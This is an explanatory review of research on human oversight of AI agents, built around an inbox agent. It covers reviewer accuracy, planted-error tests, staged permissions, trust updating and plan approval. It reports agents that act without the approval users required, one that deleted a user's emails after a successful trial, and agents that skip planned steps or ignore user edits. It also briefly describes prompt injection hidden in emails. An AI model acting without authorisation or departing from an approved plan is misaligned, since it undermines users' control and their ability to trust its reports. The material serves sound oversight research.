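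These ratios suit advice better than delegated action because an agent's user usually hasn't worked out their own answer first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can make their own prediction about each case. Raees and Papangelis likewise note that the approaches they reviewed assume the person makes the final decision instead of handing execution to the AI. But someone who asks an agent to find an unused subscription has probably not searched the receipts. Researchers could make participants search first, but those participants would then have done much of the task and would notice a wrong choice more easily than an ordinary user.

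Many of an agent's steps also have more than one good answer. It can file newsletters by sender or by topic, and a user who would have chosen differently has not caught a mistake. The ratios remain useful where the user has a definite answer, such as which of two services they meant. For most actions, researchers can more simply record whether the action was right and whether the user stopped it.

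### Telling good actions from bad ones

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out signals from noise, provides a measure for this. It uses the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions they stop. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

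The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A reviewer who stops the same percentage of harmful and harmless actions has a d' of 0, whatever that percentage is.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and 20 of the requests are for dangerous actions. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each approve 970 requests and refuse 30.

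| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous actions refused | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Harmless actions refused | 12 of 980 | 27 of 980 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| d' | about 3.5 | about 0.9 |

A company that looked only at approval rates could not tell the reviewers apart, although Ana let two dangerous actions through and Ben let through 17. Ben could catch more dangerous actions by refusing more often, but if he caught half of them this way, without getting better at recognising them, he would also refuse about 185 harmless ones.

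A reassuring display can have the opposite effect, leading people to approve more of everything, which lowers both rates and leaves d' unchanged. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers need to separate the two rates. In its experiment on AI advice, explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

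The formula assumes that harmless and dangerous actions create impressions of danger that follow bell curves of equal width. It breaks down if someone catches everything or nothing, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly in those cases. It also gives every dangerous action the same weight, though sending passwords to a stranger is far worse than archiving a bill. With only 20 dangerous actions, Ben's true catch rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 38%, and Ana's between 68% and 99%.

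The biggest practical difficulty is finding the dangerous actions that a reviewer approved. Unless somebody checks Ben's 970 approvals again, nobody knows that 17 of them were mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, users work with an agent as usual, but researchers have deliberately made some of its actions wrong. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The researchers might have the inbox agent select the photo storage instead of the video service, put a bank letter among the newsletters, or report a cancellation that never happened. Each error should be matched with a correct action that looks much like it, because the false alarm rate means little if all the correct actions are obviously correct.

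Planting errors more often gives a more precise catch rate, but one that is less representative of ordinary use. For a catch rate near 50%, 20 planted errors give a margin of about 22 percentage points either way, and 100 give about 10. The quickest way to collect that many is to make the agent wrong very often. Schemmer and colleagues did this with their hotel reviews. Their model was 86% accurate overall, but they selected the cases so that half of its advice was wrong. This provides plenty of data on how people handle wrong advice, but people who keep meeting errors start to look for them, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it more often.

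A test of confirmation steps should therefore keep errors rare and use more people. If 100 users each review 50 actions, one of which is wrong, the researchers get 100 errors at the same 2% rate as in the example of Ana and Ben. They can use the result to describe the group but not to rank individuals, since even a user who caught five planted errors out of five might miss almost half of such errors in the long run.

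The best source of realistic errors is a record of mistakes that agents have made. The agent should present them in its usual tone because, as *Are You Sure?* (2026) explains, fluent and confident behaviour makes an agent's suggestions more persuasive. Absurd errors or plans full of obvious gaps would produce a misleadingly high catch rate. The plans that seem to have misled participants in the study by He and colleagues were plausible. The researchers should also show the same screens to experts who know that an error is present. If the experts can't find it either, the display has left out necessary information, and more attention from users would not help.

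An agent can produce the right result but misjudge what it has permission to do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which participants read four simulated week-long logs of an agent doing jobs such as grocery shopping. In one log, the agent keeps acting without the approval the user required. In another, it keeps making suggestions even though the user told it to go ahead. Participants rate their trust after days two, four and seven. The final outcomes are correct in every log, so if trust falls in the log with the missing approvals, a bad result cannot be the cause.

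Users should not expect the errors, so the researchers can describe the study truthfully but incompletely, for example as a study of how people work with an inbox agent. They should vary where the errors fall, begin with a run of correct work, and give no feedback until the end, because a user who learns of one mistake will watch for the next. The first error each person meets usually provides the cleanest evidence, so the researchers should analyse it separately. Afterwards they can ask whether people suspected a test. A simpler option is to tell users at the start that some actions will be wrong. This avoids the deception, but users will probably catch a higher share of errors than they would in everyday use.

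Any such test misleads people to some extent, so it needs safeguards. The software must block a planted action from taking effect even if the user approves it, which means using invented accounts or a copy of the inbox. Participants should agree beforehand to a study that withholds some details, and afterwards they should get a full explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. An employer who tests staff this way should not use the results to punish individuals, especially when each person has been shown only one or two errors.

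Planting errors in a product that people rely on is harder to justify. A customer who discovers that the agent deliberately chose the wrong subscription may reasonably stop trusting it. Planted errors also create a safety risk, because users who know about the tests might mistake a real dangerous action for another test and approve it. A company can avoid both problems by asking for volunteers, or by checking a random sample of approved actions for real mistakes.

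### Why use can rise when trust does not

Surveys in 2026 measured both how much people trust agents and what they would let agents do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States about 45 situations from everyday life and work. For each situation, participants rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, and said how far the AI should take the lead. They preferred agents with bounded autonomy. They also said whether automation would take away the value of doing something oneself. This is a reason not to delegate that has little to do with trust. For example, someone may trust an agent to write a birthday message but still want to write it themselves.

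*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found a correlation of 0.48 between people's expertise and their trust in delegating to AI. The expertise score includes how often people use AI for each skill, so the correlation may partly reflect AI use rather than knowledge of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they give coding agents in practice, because earlier research had asked only how much they would accept. Researchers could check these self-reports against the agents' logs.

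Each of these surveys was taken at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether trust or use has risen. But use could grow for several reasons while trust stays level or falls.

Using an agent can be worthwhile even for someone who doubts it. Suppose a user believes that the agent finds the right subscription only seven times in ten. Checking its choice takes one minute, and finding the subscription by hand takes ten. If the agent waits for the check before it cancels anything, using it takes four minutes on average, because the user always spends one minute checking and three times in ten spends another ten minutes searching. As agents get faster and cheaper, more tasks become worth giving to them, even if trust stays the same. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* similarly notes that people may see an AI tool as untrustworthy and still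 decide to follow its advice.

Doubt about agents can even increase their use. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* usually gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident if their results are similar. This precaution would appear in usage statistics as twice as much use.

People may also give a better agent harder work. A user who trusted an agent with newsletters last year may now let it handle subscriptions, where it still makes mistakes. If asked to rate their trust in the agent overall, the user might give the same rating in both years, even though the agent has improved at each task and the user relies on it for more.

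Finally, average trust can change because the group of users changes. Suppose 100 early users rate their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average. A year later their average has risen to 5.2, but another 100 people, who are more cautious, have joined with an average of 4.4. The number of users has doubled and average trust has fallen to 4.8, even though the early users trust the agent more than before. Researchers can detect this only by surveying the same people again about the same tasks.

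## Establishing trust before relying on an agent

Someone who has just installed an agent has no experience with it. They have to decide what to let it do before it first opens their inbox, and most of the evidence they have comes from other people and other tasks.

### What a newcomer can go on

An agent's reputation helps users rule out products that are fraudulent or barely work. It is less useful for predicting how well the agent will work for a particular person, because results depend partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user understood the task. Success was verified, by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or above. The method may exaggerate the gap, because the ratings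 of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and a user whose session goes smoothly can look more expert. Still, a newcomer who reads an expert's praise for an agent should probably expect somewhat worse results.

Developers' published test results are more precise, but they cover tasks the developer chose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in four other countries, warns that security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. A high capability score is also weak evidence that an agent will ask before acting. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* tested 23 combinations of models and agent software in simulated everyday tasks. Agents' capability scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.34) with how often they acted as independently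 as the user wanted. The most capable model, Claude Opus 5, did so in about half of cases.

A developer's stated limits are more credible than its claims of success, since companies have little reason to invent weaknesses. If the developer warns that the agent struggles with account pages, the user knows to cancel a subscription by hand. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that the agent can do a task, because the developer may never have tested it. The Australian guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude many people's inboxes.

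A first trial is the only one of these sources that involves the user's own email. It works best on a question the user can already answer, such as which subscriptions they were paying for last year. A trial can quickly expose a misunderstanding, for example if the agent counts receipts as newsletters, but it is a poor test of reliability. An agent that picks the right subscription 70% of the time will still pass three trials in a row about a third of the time.

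### Widening permission in stages

The user doesn't have to settle the question on the first day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access, extending it as evaluations justify, and withdrawing it after failures. For the inbox, that could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
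| Read-only | List newsletters and subscriptions | The user checks the lists against the inbox and receipts and finds them right | It opens accounts or emails unrelated to the task |
| Drafts for approval | Propose what to archive and which subscription to cancel | The user has checked about 30 separate proposals and corrected none | The user has to correct several proposals |
| Reversible actions | Archive newsletters without asking | Spot checks over several months find nothing important in the archive | The user has to rescue an important email |
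| Wider permission | Cancel subscriptions below a set price | None: only the user can raise the price | It cancels the wrong service, or its model or tools change |

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a formal version of such a scheme. The agent holds a separate permission for each skill, so it could archive newsletters alone while still needing approval for cancellations. To be promoted, it must have a correction rate (the share of its outputs that people correct) below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person must also authorise the promotion. The software withdraws permission without authorisation when corrections rise too far or when the work stops resembling what the agent has handled before. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense because an unnecessary demotion only means a few extra approvals for the user, while a decline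 that nobody notices can do much more harm.

Taken literally, Weber and Taneja's promotion rule would hold back a perfect agent, since a correction rate that starts at zero cannot fall. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional errors to test for this. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's drafts, as judged by another model, so it does not show whether the stages prevent harm.

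Anthropic's Claude Code team followed a similar path when it handed part of its code review to an automated reviewer, as Cat Wu describes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". When a faulty change caused an incident, the team added it to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer had to pass. Engineers still review changes to the core of the product. Wu did not mention how many issues the 100% was based on, and a perfect score is far weaker evidence if it covers ten issues rather than a thousand.

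### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a failure. If it fails at a true rate of p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications. After 30 clean runs, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and after 300, as high as 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

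Whether 10% is acceptable depends on the harm. A user might tolerate it when the agent archives newsletters, which stay searchable, but not when it permanently deletes messages. Some tasks are also too rare for a record to build up. Someone who cancels three subscriptions a year would need ten years to reach 30 cancellations, so their own experience can't realistically justify letting the agent cancel without approval. They can still limit the damage by restricting the agent to services they could easily rejoin.

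Users can easily overcount the tasks an agent has done correctly. An agent that correctly archives 400 newsletters in one afternoon may have applied one rule to all of them, so they are not 400 independent tests. If the rule was "archive anything with an unsubscribe link", the agent will wrongly archive the first important email that has one, such as a notice from a school.

The rule also assumes that the user notices every failure. If the user catches only a share c of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × c). Ben, the reviewer in the earlier example, stopped 15% of dangerous actions. If he saw no failures in 300 tasks, the true failure rate could still be almost 7%.

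### When an old record stops counting

An agent's track record predicts its future work only if the agent and its tasks stay much the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists changes that can make an earlier permission outdated, including a new model, a new tool and a new phase of the task.

A new model may interpret the same request differently. Willison told Wu that he knew which jobs he could leave to Claude Opus 4.8 without close review, but did not know how to quickly build the same trust in its successor, Fable. Wu answered that the team reruns its whole set of tests on each new model. A user could do this on a small scale by keeping ten old requests with known answers and repeating them after an update, provided they know the model has changed. Ten correct answers would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so this check would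 catch a severe drop in quality but could easily miss a modest one.

A larger task gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of failing and the agent never repairs a mistake, a ten-step task fails about 10% of the time and a 50-step task about 39%. Larger tasks can also cause problems that don't appear in a small trial. For example, one agent deleted emails from its user's inbox after a trial had gone well.

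A new tool makes new kinds of harm possible. An agent that has only read receipts has no record of handling payments. Zhang and Zhang point out that the risk can change even when the agent and its tools do not, such as when the agent moves from drafting replies to sending them. If an agent has drafted 300 good replies but the user sent them all, nobody knows how well the agent chooses recipients or when to send.

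For this reason Zhang and Zhang want users to set an outer limit on the agent's freedom. Good performance can earn the agent more freedom within that limit, but only a new decision by the user can let it go further. They argue that competence at ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, because an attacker looks for the one case that will make the agent fail. Zhang and Zhang prove that the limit holds if software outside the agent's control correctly checks every protected action. The proof does not cover mistakes within the limit. An agent allowed to cancel services costing under £20 a month can still cancel the wrong one.

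### First impressions and first mistakes

People rarely judge an agent by this kind of arithmetic. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks, and participants repeatedly estimated it. Those more inclined to trust automation gave higher estimates before they had seen any results. As results came in, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the results warranted a drop from 90% to 70%, a typical participant would have lowered their estimate to about 80%.

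Impressions also spread from one task to the next. Participants whose final estimate for one task was ten points higher started the next task with an estimate three or four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable in real products, where the same model does both tasks and a better model may do both better. But sorting newsletters well for a week is weak evidence that an agent will cancel subscriptions correctly, and a user who starts out too confident and adjusts at half speed will take a long time to correct the mistake.

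Trust can also grow without the system improving. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people's trust in a small robot rose over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. The paper concludes from such studies that people adapt more easily to repeated failures of the same kind than to unpredictable ones. A user whose agent always mistakes receipts for newsletters can learn to check the receipts, but wouldn't know what to check if the mistakes seemed random.

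Research on algorithm aversion has found that people abandon algorithms after seeing even small mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a milder reaction. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, each chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants undervalued the tool most when it made only one error. Between one error and five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the value of a chance fell by 20 cents. Some of their caution may have been justified, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Every participant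 saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much a first error lowers bids.

People also differ widely in how they react to false statements by language models. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

Acting without permission may do more damage than ordinary mistakes. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 30 participants rated simulated logs in which every job turned out correctly. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had followed the user's wishes about approval then ignored them, and rose by 1.27 when an agent that had ignored those wishes then followed them. In one sequence, where the agent followed the wishes, ignored them once and then followed them again, trust started at 4.43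 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate.

That lasting loss is not necessarily an overreaction, since an agent that oversteps once in three jobs has a poor record. The participants were reading about a week in someone else's life, and real users might forgive more slowly or more quickly. Participants tolerated needless questions more readily than unauthorised actions. When the user had asked to approve actions, participants in 68% of comparisons preferred an agent that asked first but left something out to one that did the whole job without asking. When the user had delegated the job fully, 85% of choices went to an agent that asked unnecessarily but did the whole job, over one that went ahead but left something out.

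Explanations can restore trust after a failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) found in an experiment that trust in a robot almost returned to its earlier level if the robot explained itself, but recovered only partly if it didn't. Whether trust should recover depends on the explanation. If the agent reports that it cancelled the wrong service because two companies have similar names, the user can check that and give the full name next time. An apology alone gives the user no reason to expect a better result.

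### How supervision changes with experience

Experiments last an hour or so, but companies can observe what people do over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, the researchers could see individual tool calls but could not link them into sessions. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions and see how much experience each user had. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the content of the interactions and did not read them.

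People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve, which lets every action go ahead without asking, in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users learning to supervise differently, moving from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

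The figures fit that interpretation, but selection could produce the same pattern. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start, and people who tried the agent and gave up are missing from the high-session end of the graph. Researchers would have to compare the same people's early and late sessions to separate learning from selection.

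Product defaults also affect how cautious users appear. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the settings, so someone who wanted auto-approve from the first day looks cautious until they find out how to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges this. Users who turn it on to avoid the prompts could then leave it on out of habit.

The rise in interruptions is better evidence of active supervision, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. Some increase would happen anyway, since users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, while those who auto-approve have to interrupt. A rough calculation suggests this probably isn't the whole explanation. If auto-approve doubled from 20% to 40% of turns and nothing else changed, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupted about 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others.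 Anthropic notes that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The increase is also small in absolute terms. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), The Decoder summarises the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less often between August and December 2025. Their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product improved over those months, so the staff may have had less to correct. Good supervision can therefore involve more or fewer interruptions, depending on the group. The study did not measure whether users interrupted the runs that were going wrong.

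Even if programmers learn to supervise this way, other users may not. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before they release it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch. Someone who lets an agent cancel subscriptions may not notice a mistake until the next bank statement.

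## Showing the plan before work starts

If an agent lists its intended steps before it starts, the user can catch a mistaken cancellation that they would otherwise notice only on their next bank statement. They can fix the mistake by changing a sentence in the plan. This works only if the user recognises the mistake and the agent does what the plan describes.

### From request to approved plan

An agent has to gather information before it can write a useful plan. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs commands to explore a program, and in most set-ups the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The inbox agent could likewise search the mailbox and the receipts without moving or cancelling anything. Without this search, its plan could do little more than restate the request.

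*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's browser agent agrees on a plan with the user. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question before it plans. It then writes a list of steps in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. Work starts only when the user accepts the list. As it works, the agent repeatedly checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works. A plan written as a program could express more complicated procedures, but fewer users could read or edit it.

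Approving a plan can also change what the agent may do without asking. In Claude Code, users can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in their place, or approve it and review each edit themselves. Users who pick auto mode will be asked to confirm few individual actions afterwards, so the plan may be their last good chance to object.

Whether they can use that chance depends on how the agent writes the plan. Here are two plans for the inbox task:

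| | Vague plan | Checkable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Items affected | "Clean up old newsletters" | Archive 400 newsletters from 31 senders (list attached) |
| Limits | None | Delete nothing, and leave anything from the school, the bank or the past 30 days |
| Assumptions | "Cancel the unused subscription" | The video service is the unused one, because there is no sign of use in the inbox since spring. Viewing on the television not checked |
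| Steps that cannot be undone | None marked | Cancelling gives up the current price of £7.99 a month, which new customers cannot get |
| Final check | "Confirm everything is done" | The account page shows the subscription as cancelled |

The vague plan, like the line "Read 3 files", would read the same whether the run was good or disastrous. The checkable plan lets someone who watches the video service on television every evening see at once that the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion.

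*Waypoint* describes a planning tool of the same name that makes coding agents write checkable plans. The agent must label each assumption as supported by evidence in the program's files, taken from another source, to be tested later, or merely asserted. It must also list what it could not inspect. One developer interviewed for the study recalled a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan showed that the agent had never seen that page.

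But users pay less attention to longer plans. Six of the ten people interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Waypoint therefore keeps the scope, assumptions and main decisions visible and collapses the details that only the agent needs. In the inbox example, the list of 31 senders could be hidden behind a button, but the name of the subscription should stay visible. Small jobs may not need a plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear or a change would have large effects, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

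### What happened when people could edit the plan

In the experiment by He and colleagues, all 248 participants worked on the same six tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. The services were simulated, so the agent never transferred real money.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. The first group accepted both the agent's plan and its actions automatically. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan. The fourth could do both.

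Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. For the execution, they compared trust with whether the outcome was correct.

| Task | Perceived risk | Agent's original plan | Calibrated trust in plan, no involvement | Correct outcomes, no involvement | Correct outcomes, involvement at both stages |
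|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | High | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | High | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Low | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Low | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | | 51% | 54% | 56% |

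Involvement helped when users had a specific fault to fix. The currency plan put both exchanges into one main step, but the agent could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. None of the people who couldn't edit the plan succeeded at this task, compared with 10–13% of those who could. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people supervise the execution raised success from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit the plan.

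Editing also damaged plans that were already good. The original alarm plan was perfect, but its average grade fell to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. When the agent then worked unsupervised, it set the alarms correctly for 75% of participants who could edit the plan, compared with 95% of those who could not. Across all six tasks, user involvement did not significantly increase correct outcomes.

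Participants who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the execution reported more effort. Both kinds of involvement lowered people's confidence at the stage where they took part. This did not make their trust more accurate, as it could have if they had become warier of the bad plans in particular. Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 50% or 51% in every group, and calibrated trust in the execution ranged from 64% to 66%.

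Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score 50%. Participants in the group with no involvement came close to doing this, distrusting 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. Their d', a signal detection measure of how well they could tell flawed plans from correct ones, was close to zero.

### Plans that look right

The plans that He and colleagues suspect misled people were neatly numbered and repeated the amounts and dates from the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

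The currency plan shows that flaws could be hard to see. It correctly included buying euros and selling dollars, but the second exchange would never happen because each main step became one action. Only someone who remembered this rule from the tutorial could spot the problem. In the credit card task, the request gave only the last five digits of the card number, but the plan had no step to look up the full number.

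Users can easily compare a plan with their request, but the two will usually match because the model wrote the plan from the request. Whether the plan will work depends on facts outside the request, such as what the tools can do or whether the user watches television. The developers interviewed for *Waypoint* said they often checked whether the agent had understood them rather than whether its proposal would work.

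The experiment probably exaggerates how badly people judged the plans. It counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent got the right outcome 78% of the time without help, and trusting the Japan plan as correct, although the unaided agent nearly always failed. The measure based on actual outcomes avoids this problem, but it did not improve when people were more involved either. Newer models would avoid many of the flaws in these plans, but their remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

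One way to expose such flaws is to show the agent's predicted action beside each step of the plan, as He and colleagues suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* similarly recommends "execution previews". In the currency task, the user would have seen two exchanges in the plan but only one action next to them.

### Why users reject so many plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, while approving single actions can become a habit.

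Another explanation is that people reject plans in order to revise them. In Claude Code's approval menu, the only way to say no is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants to add a step may also choose this option. A 39% rejection rate could therefore occur even if users eventually accepted every plan, with about 64 revision requests per 100 accepted plans.

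*Waypoint* reports an experiment in which 16 developers each planned one software feature with the built-in plan mode of either Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents presented 39 versions of their plans, and the developers sent back 21 of them, or 54%. All 16 developers eventually accepted a plan. Of their 54 requests and questions, only 20 concerned what the software should do, how to build it or how to test it. Most of the rest were about how the plan was presented, what something meant or how to run the session.

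A user normally has to read part of a plan to ask for a change, so revision still involves some scrutiny. But rejection rates have the same weakness as approval rates. If 39% of plans need changes and 3% of actions are unsafe, users who review both equally carefully would produce Anthropic's figures. Rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* cites a coding tool, HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans.

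The results from He and colleagues are another reason for caution. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but the 121 as a group judged plans no more accurately than participants who could not edit them. Researchers could test Anthropic's interpretation by planting similar errors, at the same rate, in plans and permission requests.

### Editing the plan together

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user, on 162 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from the simulated user, which had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. The simulated user could also help while the agent worked, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, so the gain did not come from planning alone. So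 an agent can benefit from a well-informed helper, but ordinary users may know much less about how to solve the task.

Twelve people then tried the system. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and several praised the agent for following its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed when it did not follow their edits. An ignored edit can be worse than no edit because the user may rely on it. For example, a user who adds "leave emails from the school" may stop watching for school emails because they believe the agent won't touch them.

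*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan for a task such as a literature search. The researcher can assign each step to either of them, run the steps one at a time, and correct a result before the agent uses it in the next step. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the software proposes new ones. A similar inbox tool would let users leave the search for receipts to the agent but choose the subscription themselves.

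Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (median rating 4 out of 5, versus 3) and about as easy to use, but its results were no more useful. They edited about a third of the steps, and many changed the plan after seeing early results, which clarified what they wanted. In the lab, most handed every step to the agent, but when seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as deep reading and working out their central ideas. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether users' trust became more accurate.

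Waypoint lets users attach comments to particular assumptions and decisions. The 16 developers planned a second feature with it, for comparison with the built-in plan modes. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes. With Waypoint, developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with six in the built-in modes, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with seven.

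They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone (3.88 out of 5, against 3.38) and trusted the tool more (3.81, against 3.25). But they did no better on a short quiz about the program and the plan. All 32 features the agents later built passed the researchers' tests, so the study had no failures to help check whether the extra trust was deserved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that people checking finished work became more confident but not clearly more accurate.

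### When the agent departs from the plan

An agent can start with a top-graded plan and still get the wrong result. In He and colleagues' experiment, this happened in 235 of the 717 runs that began with such a plan. In most of these 235 runs, the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

Agents can also depart from a plan because they learn something new. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes updating the plan after seeing results in its definition of an agent. Some departures are harmless. If the video company has moved its "cancel" button to another page, the user will want the agent to look for it. But suppose the account page shows that the video service is part of the user's phone contract, so cancelling one ends both. An agent that continues may still be working towards "cancel the video subscription", but the user never approved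 losing their phone service.

Agents sometimes skip steps in a plan for no good reason. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents. The standard plan told an agent to find the fault, write a test that reproduced it, fix it and check the fix, but nothing forced the agent to comply. One model, GPT-5 mini, usually skipped the reproduction test. The paper suggests that a plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate in the text the model is working from. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more faults. However, agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so stricter compliance helps only if the plan is good. The plans in this study came from developers' standing instructions, and users had not approved them.

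In the *Waypoint* experiment, agents carried out all 32 approved plans unattended, and the researchers checked whether the agents had followed the requests that participants had added. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in plans from the built-in modes. The requests differed in kind between the two groups, so the tool may not explain the whole gap. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the built-in modes concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. One agent stopped before it reached the planned web and mobile changes, yet its work passed all of the researchers' tests. Similarly, the inbox agent could press "cancel" as planned but skip the final look at the account page.

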